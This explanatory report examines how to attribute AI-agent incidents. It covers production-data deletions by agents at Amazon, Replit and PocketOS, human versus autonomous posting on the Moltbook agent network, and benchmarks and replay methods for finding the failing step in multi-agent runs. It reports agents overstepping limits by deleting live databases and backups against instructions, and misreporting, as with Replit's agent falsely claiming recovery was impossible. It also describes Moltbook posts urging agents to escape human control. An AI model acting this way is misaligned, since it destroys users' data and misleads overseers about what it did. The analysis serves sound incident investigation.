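Amazon's argument concerns the second factor, and its new review rule changes the third. Suppose that engineers do 1,000 maintenance tasks a year with a faulty role and no review, and choose to delete a live environment once in 10,000 tasks. That gives one outage every ten years. If an agent doing the same work chooses deletion once in 200 tasks, there will be five outages a year. Correcting the role prevents both kinds. But a company that doesn't know which of its roles are faulty would have a good reason to care which number applies. (The numbers are invented.)

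Agents, people and scripts may cause incidents at different rates. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents make different kinds of mistakes from people and can act in ways people would never expect. Overly broad permissions may do little harm for years if engineers rarely think of using them, then cause trouble once an agent has them. A script differs from both because its author decides in advance what it will do and a colleague can read it before it runs.

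Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its published statements include no figures. TechRadar reports that the company wants 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, so even a small difference in error rates could matter.

Amazon could settle the question with its own records by counting how often agents, engineers and scripts tried to delete a live environment per thousand similar tasks done with similar permissions. The tasks must be similar because engineers may give agents mostly routine work, which would make the agents look safer than they are. The sample would also have to be large. If engineers completed 3,000 tasks without a deletion attempt, their true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

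A replay would be quicker for the agent. Amazon could give Kiro the original request in a copy of the environment, with the same permissions, and repeat this 100 times, because an AI model can respond differently to the same request. If Kiro deleted the environment in 90 runs, something in the request or the setup probably caused this, and engineers could look for it. If it did so in only one run, they would have little to correct in the request and would have to rely mainly on permissions and review.

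Public lists of incidents can't replace this comparison. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Comparing the risks of agents and people would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely and a similar count for people.

### Bad advice from an old wiki

Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026, this time about its retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four severe incidents in one week. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that internal documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the tools' reputation.

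Amazon replied that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one engineer's error spread too far.

Whether that is right depends on what the wiki said. If the page itself contained the bad instruction, an engineer without the tool might have read it and done the same thing, in which case the AI would not be a but-for cause. If the page was merely old and the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, the error might not have happened without the tool. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests the second possibility, but confirming it would require seeing the page and the tool's answer. In either case, the weak safeguards would be a but-for cause of the wider damage.

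### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent misreporting its own actions happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was spending 12 days building an application with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes software. The agent deleted a live database with thousands of entries during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, according to Fortune (2025). The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands.

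When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. According to a post by Lemkin that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent also said he could not recover the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. He later found that the rollback worked.

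Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had apparently "lied" and tried to cover up what it had done. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, according to SaaStr, so it may have produced a plausible answer without knowing the right one. The Stack found that Replit did document in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reverses database changes. But missing documentation doesn't fully explain the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version, because that claim was about its own actions. Giving an agent the right manual won't help much if it also misreports what it has done.

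Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, was more direct than Amazon. In a post quoted by NDTV, he wrote that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. It also promised a postmortem and a mode for planning with the agent without risking users' code.

The data loss required both the agent's choice and the lack of separation between the development and production databases. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only development data. The agent's false statement about recovery came after the deletion and so did not cause it, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and not tried the rollback.

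### Why a confession is only a lead

When asked why it did something, a language model writes a new answer based on the conversation so far and on patterns it learned in training. The conversation may still include its earlier commands, but the model has no reliable way to look up the calculations that produced them. "I panicked" is a common human explanation for a sudden mistake, so a model could well write it whether or not anything like panic happened.

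The user's questions also influence the agent's answers. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, which assumes that it did something wrong. An agent that tends to agree with its user may accept a false accusation as readily as a true one.

Investigators can still use such an account if they split it into claims and check each one. Database logs can show whether the agent deleted the data, and comparing its commands with its instructions can show whether it broke them. Trying the rollback tests whether recovery is possible. Ordinary logs can't confirm that the agent "panicked" because of empty queries, but a replay could test whether the empty results led to the deletion. An engineer could restart the session many times from just before the deletion, returning empty results in half the runs and normal results in the other half. If the agent deleted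 the database equally often in both, the empty results probably weren't the cause, though the confession would still have been useful for suggesting what to test.

An agent's confession can also draw attention away from the infrastructure. In April 2026, PocketOS founder Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, which hosted both. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated.

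Such a list can show at most that the agent had the rules and broke them. It doesn't explain why one command could delete the backups along with the data. Backups out of the command's reach would have let PocketOS recover most of what it lost. Crane blamed the companies behind the tools, while many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) describes in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*.

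### Cases with a specific technical cause

Some later cases have a more specific explanation. Fortune describes a deletion by Claude Code that the developer Alexey Grigorev traced to a mistake in setting up a new laptop. In September 2026, SC Media UK reported another loss in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* appears to cover the same incident, identifies the agent as Claude Code, and gives the deletion time as 103 seconds.

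A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that deletes a folder without checking for junctions may follow one and delete files outside that folder. An ordinary clean-up script can make the same mistake, so the argument that any tool could have done it is stronger here than in the Kiro case. An investigator could test this argument by running such a script on a copy of the same folders. If the script deleted the same files, the handling of junctions would be enough to explain how the damage spread, but not why the agent started deleting.

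## Agent behavior and human prompting on Moltbook

The coding-agent cases each involved one AI agent. In late January 2026, tens of thousands of agents joined Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents. Within days, they seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. If this behavior arose from agents responding to one another, it would be emergent interaction on a large scale. The main competing explanation was that humans had directly caused it.

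### A social network for AI agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with his own agent so that bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind", according to Fortune (2026). Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an AI agent running on its owner's computer. Owners direct their agents to join and usually give them a simple personality.

In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, Nolan (2026) reported agents "apparently inventing religions" and writing manifestos against humanity. One religion, Crustafarianism, had a lobster god and five tenets, and described consciousness as a kind of molting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the most detailed attempt to find out who was behind the posts, recounts that Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

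There were early reasons to doubt that Moltbook's agents were acting on their own. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its records showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that outsiders could have posted anything under any agent's name. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

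Researchers have made very different assumptions about human involvement on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society with no humans in the loop. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether an agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated. Li tried to distinguish these cases by the timing of agents' posts.

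### Timing as a fingerprint

OpenClaw has a scheduler, the *heartbeat*, that wakes an agent at set intervals. At each heartbeat, a Moltbook agent downloads a checklist from the site, reads the latest posts, may write something, and then stops until the next one. In the first week, the interval was at least four hours. An owner can also tell an agent to post at any time.

Li reasoned that agents left to their heartbeats would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would disturb the pattern. The latest version of the study covers 226,938 posts, 447,043 comments and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the *coefficient of variation* of the gaps between posts:

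coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Suppose one agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another agent's gaps are 0.2, 9, 1 and 5.8 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 3.6, so the coefficient is about 0.90.

| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
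|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The second agent in the example therefore counts as mixed. With so few gaps, the classification can depend on the formula. The standard deviation formula for small samples gives 1.04 instead of 0.90, which would make the agent human-influenced. More than 80% of the agents had posted too rarely for Li to classify them.

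### Other causes of irregular timing

An agent can follow its heartbeat exactly and still post irregularly, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats would have a coefficient of about 0.71 and count as mixed. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. Nobody has prompted the agent in either case, so the method partly measures how often an agent posts.

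The schedule also changed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the heartbeat interval went from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, within Li's fourteen-day window. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, with ten four-hour gaps followed by 40 half-hour gaps, would have a coefficient of variation of 1.17, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

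Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of Moltbook agents, lists more everyday causes of irregular posting. A mention from another user can wake the agent early. The site may limit the agent's requests and force it to retry, the owner may run out of paid usage, or somebody may close the laptop it runs on. Lewis accepts that very regular posting shows automation but considers irregular posting only weak evidence of human involvement.

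*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours. Zhang and colleagues took this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively, but the peaks could also come from scheduled agents on computers that are off or closed at night.

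Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their 40-day study and classified the timing of 99 as irregular. Most of the agents' actions came in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, and one account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. These results rule out the general principle that regular timing distinguishes machines from people. They don't directly refute Li's classification, because Li left out comments to avoid this kind of burst.

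Regular timing can show that a scheduler triggered a post, but not that the agent chose the subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as programmable personas, because owners write the files that set their beliefs, topics and posting rules. If an owner writes "argue that humans are obsolete" into such a file, the agent can post hostile messages on schedule without being prompted again. People can also instruct agents to act independently. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers' instructions for one agent included "Do not wait for human input."

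Li acknowledges having no sample of posts known to be prompted or unprompted to check the method against. In the abstract, Li writes that the timing signal agrees with independent evidence from post content and account ownership. But when discussing the larger dataset, Li reports no significant link between timing and content, and relies mainly on the site's shutdown to validate the method.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

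After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's access key. Li reports that the outage lasted 44 hours and treats it as a natural experiment. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the reset affected autonomous and human-operated agents differently, as expected if the classification is right.

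The 36.9% appears to come from an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer days and included agents with only three posts. In the latest classification, the human-influenced share is 54.8%, so the 87.7% among early returners is 1.6 times the overall share rather than 2.4 times. The 87.7% may also need updating if it comes from the earlier version. Both overall figures are imperfect comparisons, because only agents that had joined before the outage could return after it. In Li's analysis of the days around January 30 to February 2, only 9.2% of active agents were in the autonomous group, so there were few autonomous agents to return.

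The order of return is also hard to interpret. Li writes in the introduction that all agents needed manual reconfiguration, including the regular ones, whose owners first had to notice the outage. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* likewise reports that the site reset all keys. If every agent needed a person to restart it, the order of return reflects which owners were paying attention. Owners who often prompt their agents would probably notice an outage sooner, which fits Li's theory, but so would owners who run fully automated advertising and check whether it is working.

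Elsewhere, Li says the opposite. The share of autonomous agents rose to 47.9% between February 3 and 6, which Li explains by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before their owners did. Li thus counts an early return by either irregular or regular agents as support for the method. The shutdown can't validate the classification if either order of return would have confirmed it.

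The outage also makes regular agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it. It has 18 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.46, so the method would classify a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. Without one, the classification would be biased for exactly the agents in the experiment, since every agent that returned has the long gap, while agents that joined later or never came back do not.

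The length of the outage is uncertain. The times in Li's methods section, from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, are about 68 hours apart. The introduction gives a start date of February 1, which would fit 44 hours. But Lewis quotes posts from February 2, and Li's data include 101 comments from that day by four accounts. Either start date would put these posts and comments in the middle of the outage, so the site must have been at least partly working. Any comparison of posts before and after the outage is subject to the same uncertainty.

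### Where the famous posts came from

Li traced six themes to the first post or comment that contained certain keywords, and then looked up the author's timing.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Drop in share of posts after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
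| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold |

Li emphasizes that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this would be unsurprising even if timing were unrelated to which agents start themes. Only four of the agents that started themes had posted enough to be classified, and the autonomous group makes up 15.3% of classified agents. Four classified agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time.

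The first post to use a keyword is also not necessarily the one that made a theme popular. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered such sophisticated content more consistent with careful human writing, but language models easily write posts like this.

The post's author seems to have been an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus once published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so nobody was typing those comments by hand. That makes a purely human author unlikely, but the owner could still have suggested the post's topic or told the agent to answer a batch of comments.

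Li's other argument is that all six themes became rarer after the restart, as one would expect if they depended on people who had lost access. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. However, the phrase "my human" also declined sharply, and Li attributes its popularity to the site's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. So a theme can decline steeply even if human prompting didn't drive it. More than 37,000 agents also posted for the first time later in the study, and their posts would have diluted the earlier themes. And if human-influenced agents returned first, the themes they had supposedly been driving should have returned early too.

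People certainly influenced Moltbook, and some of the most widely shared examples were fake. But Li's claim that the viral narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is stronger than the timing data support. To determine the origin of a particular post, investigators would need the agent's own records, which show whether the scheduler or a message from the owner activated it, and the personality file in use at the time.

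### Four accounts and a voting fault

Li's evidence of coordination is much stronger. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the first part of the study, or 32.4%. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps came on one day, February 5. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together so often, so one script was probably working through a list of posts.

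It is less certain that one person controlled all four accounts. Their comments varied more than those of ordinary agents, which Li notes is unexpected for a single operator, although varied prompts could explain it. The 32.4% is a share of only the comments Li collected. Over the full fourteen days, Li collected 11.6% of all comments on the site, so the accounts' true share could be quite different.

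Three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. The posts urged agents to break free of human control and scored between about 586,000 and 731,000. Posts containing attacks scored six times as high on average as other posts, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the site rewarded such content. By their counts, however, the top four posts made up more than half of the total score of all attack posts.

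Those four scores may not reflect what agents liked. Zhang and colleagues describe another post that reported a race condition in the voting system, much like the one behind the overdrawn bank account, and included a program that exploited it by sending 50 votes at once. In the later, much larger dataset, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so the site had probably corrected the scores or removed the posts. If so, the apparent enthusiasm for rebellion was largely an infrastructure artifact, created by somebody exploiting the race condition.

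### Institutions without conversations

Zhang and colleagues studied 27,269 agents over nine days and reported that governance, economies and organized religion had emerged spontaneously within three to five days. They detected these institutions by counting keywords, including 99,952 mentions related to governance, but an agent can write about voting without taking part in any government. Crustafarianism, a religion on the site, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. The researchers leave open whether agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data. Only 646 posts were hostile to humans, compared with 13,644 friendly ones.

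*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that more than four million Moltbook posts follow statistical patterns also seen in human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention, and describes these dynamics as emergent. Several mechanisms can produce such patterns, as with the sizes of blackouts, so the patterns are weak evidence about whether the agents influenced each other.

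Direct measures suggest that agents on Moltbook have very few two-way exchanges. Reciprocity is the share of connections in which both agents respond to each other. Li found 1.09%, Zhang and colleagues 4.1%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The studies used different samples and periods, which makes this the best-replicated finding about Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues also found that 88.8% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment.

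This may partly be an artifact of the checklist, which had no step for checking replies to one's own posts until about March 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The site then made such replies the first priority. Over the next four days, the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%, so either the missing step was not the main reason or the change needed more time to take effect.

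Zerhoudi and colleagues treat this and five other changes to the instruction files as natural experiments. These make better experiments than the shutdown because the old and new instructions are on record, but some of the effects are doubtful. On February 8, the site limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average first-day activity then fell by 88%, from about 33 actions to four. Posts barely changed, so comments must have dropped from about 29 per agent to fewer than one, which a limit of 20 can't explain. After a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum, such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so nearly all of the drop came from a general decline in posting.

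Low reciprocity doesn't exclude emergent interaction, because agents can pick up ideas from posts they never answer. Lewis traces the spread of one such idea, the *isnād*, which is the chain of narrators Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet. AI-Noon, an agent whose owners had configured it for a Muslim household, introduced the idea on January 29. Another agent, eudaemon_0, used it when discussing how to check whether software for agents was safe. By February 8, other accounts had used the term in 4,618 posts and comments. Of these, 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0 and only 34 mentioned AI-Noon.

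This idea probably came from how a person configured an agent, but its spread looks like agents reacting to one another. However, most of the 4,618 items name neither agent, and some may come from scripts that repeat the same text. A stronger test would compare agents that had eudaemon_0's posts in their feeds with similar agents that did not, and check which began using the word.

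## Finding the failing step in teams of language-model agents

Agents on Moltbook seldom answered one another, but developers also build small teams of AI agents in which each agent does part of a task and passes its result on. When a team fails, the developer usually has a trace of the run and wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Researchers call finding that mistake *failure attribution*, and since 2025 they have been measuring how well AI models can do it.

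### How an early error surfaces late

Each agent in a team is a language model. It receives, as text, its instructions, messages from other agents and the results of any tools it has used, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. It then writes either a message to another agent or a request for the surrounding software to run a tool. Each message or request is one step.

Suppose a team of agents has to find the cheapest supplier of a part. At step 4, the research agent copies a price from last year's list and sends only the number to the analyst. The analyst computes the total at step 9, a checking agent confirms the arithmetic at step 12, and a writing agent recommends the wrong supplier at step 15. The trace shows the first wrong total under the analyst's name and the wrong recommendation under the writer's, although both handled their inputs correctly. The checker could have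 found the error only by opening the price list. There was also no error message pointing to step 4. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail silently in this way.

Errors can also spread through files. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from a correct copy, but only 36.5% when they had to build on the code left by earlier repairs.

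### Two studies from 2025

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset that made attribution measurable. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Of these, 126 came from teams assembled by a program and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. Human experts discussed each failure until they agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. They judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning anything.

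Zhang's team then tried three ways to have a language model find the same answer. The model read the whole log at once, judged the steps one at a time, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures that occur in these systems. Experts read 150 traces and identified 14 failure types in three groups: faults in system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. An AI model then helped label more than 1,600 traces from seven systems.

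To check that the types were clear, the team measured how often labelers agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The experts agreed with one another at κ = 0.88, and the AI labeler agreed with them at κ = 0.77. κ adjusts for chance agreement, so if two people would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time.

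A high kappa shows that people read the traces the same way, but not that the labeled fault caused the failure. Cemri's team found that problems with checking results were also common in successful runs. A developer who finds one in a failed run therefore can't assume that fixing it would have helped.

### How much the scores have improved

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a step score of 55.2% on the automatically assembled teams in Who&When, the best as of August 2026. One model turns the trace into a graph that links each action to any earlier action whose work it reused in a way connected to the failure. A second model starts near the visible failure and follows the links backward. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the original log that the error was already there.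 In the supplier example, it would go from the recommendation to the analyst's total and then to the research agent's price.

The table gives some of the results that Bakish and colleagues list. CHIEF is the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, and the first two rows show results for 2025 methods rerun with a newer model.

| Method and model | Step, assembled teams | Agent, assembled teams | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, hand-designed team |
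|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| One step at a time, Claude Opus 5 | 42.4% | 54.4% | 25.9% | 58.6% |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.6% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 72.4% |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to have come from better models, because the simplest method now identifies the right step in 46.4% of the assembled teams' failures. How the steps are presented also matters, especially for weaker models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, the older Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 20.6% to 48.4%.

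The latest gains are small relative to the size of the dataset. The previous record was 51.6%, so the new one amounts to about four more correct answers out of 125. On the hand-designed team, the best methods all found the right step in 17 of 58 cases. A trained model, *ASCon* (2026), identifies the right step in 63.9% of cases and the right agent in 81.6%, but on a different benchmark.

These logs leave out part of what each agent received, so some errors may be impossible to find in them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a dataset with full execution traces and systems that researchers can rerun, and found that both improved failure attribution.

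The labels are also open to question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, because they assume different things about how the team should have solved the task. A method can also score well without using any information about what the agents did. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the collections they examined. This rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by rerunning the task. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on such a rule.

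### Correcting a step and running the rest again

An investigator can apply the but-for test to a single step by correcting that step in a replay and letting the agents continue from there. Many attribution methods estimate the result without running the replay. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, has a model judge whether a repair would have prevented the failure. This takes fewer resources than a replay, but the model's judgment can be plausible and still wrong.

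Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, carried out such replays on 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online retailer. Each failure involved one AI agent rather than a team. They gave 13 current models the full trace and asked each to name one step and a replacement action for it. They then restored the simulation to its exact state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, and also replayed the agent's own action five times from the same point, which they call the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

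The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one of the tasks, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued several refunds, sent an email and finished at step 44, but failed the automatic check because the email was missing something. The models proposed different repairs, including these:

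| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up order O-53716 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The proposed change to the refund made things worse, although it was only one step away from the right answer. The placebo results also support blaming the email. When replayed from step 42, the agent was free to write the email again and succeeded three times out of five. A replay from step 43 repeats the faulty email, and the agent recovered only once. Nine of the 13 models proposed a new email at step 43, and 43 of their 45 continuations succeeded.

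Across all 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, and the worst raised it by 32.3. No two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with other models was a poor predictor of success. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repairing failures.

A successful repair does not always show where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would work. An operator who wants the task done can accept either repair, while a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know about step 5.

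Another approach is to let the agent decide again at a step, without giving it a correction. Shah (2026) shows in *Causal Agent Replay* that this can make harmless early steps look like causes. Suppose a failed run has three steps, and only the second, which goes wrong half the time, affects the outcome. Restarting from step 1 also repeats the decision at step 2, so restarting from either step cuts the failure rate from 100% to 50%. Restarting from step 3 changes nothing. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference. This rule found the right step in a test with a known answer, but Shah tried it on artificial models rather than real failures.

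### How many reruns a test needs

Suppose a failed run would succeed in 20% of reruns with no changes and in 60% after a correction. A developer who tries the correction once has a 40% chance of seeing it fail, and may then reject a correct diagnosis. A useless correction would still appear to work 20% of the time.

The developer therefore needs a group of reruns with the correction and another without it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

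*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. For 20% and 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.16, or about 20 reruns in each group. Stricter tests for small samples need closer to 28. With only five in each group, such a test would detect the improvement about 14% of the time. Five reruns are enough for Canale and Soulis to compare averages over 62 failures, but usually too few to settle a single incident. Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect, and an improvement from 20% to 30% would take about 290 reruns in each group.

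Testing every step is rarely practical. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* had 66 steps on average, so testing every step of a run that long, with 20 reruns in each of the two groups, would take 2,640 reruns. About three steps would also seem to matter by chance alone. Reading the trace first can reduce the number of steps to test. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labeled step in 84% of the assembled teams' failures, so a developer who trusted it would have at most seven steps to test.

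### Why the same run comes out differently

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Even at zero, identical requests often produce different answers.

This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision and round the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain a huge number of sums, and when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later word then builds on a different text, and an agent may end up using a different tool.

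Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that identical requests can get different answers mainly because batch sizes vary. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The answer to one person's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. In one of the paper's tests, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the researchers rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the server was slower.

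Hardware can also affect a model's output. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and co-authors in which the type and count of processors and the number format changed models' answers and accuracy. Some software for running models, including SGLang, now offers a reproducible mode, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. But customers of a hosted model usually can't control how the provider runs it, and Shah notes that some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting.

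Investigators would need more than one rerun even if the model were perfectly reproducible. Reproducibility would help them recreate the run up to the suspected step, but everything after the correction is new. The model would produce the same continuation every time, and that continuation might succeed by luck. To learn how often the correction works, investigators would have to vary something harmless between reruns, such as the random numbers used to choose words.

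The rest of the system also has to return to the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with saved copies of a simulated environment in which a tool sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so only the environment could cause differences. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when it failed 20% of the time.

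The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Once the researchers saved the generator's position too, all 24 cases matched. An investigator should therefore first replay the run unchanged and compare the replay with the original, not just with other replays. In this test the differences never affected the final grade, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem.

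Replays can also go wrong if the investigator corrects the conversation without restoring the files or other data the agent changed. If an agent deleted a file and the investigator only removes the mistake from its messages, the file will still be missing even though the message history implies it exists. A replay on a live system could also send a customer a second refund, so Shah demonstrates the method only with simulated tools.

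### When no single step is to blame

Most of these methods have to name one agent and one step. CHIEF instructs its model to select a single step even when agents are stuck in a loop or data went wrong as it passed between them. A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids disputed labels by copying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. This produced 12,326 failures with known answers, but each has a single inserted cause, so the benchmark can't test whether a method would recognize a failure with no single cause.

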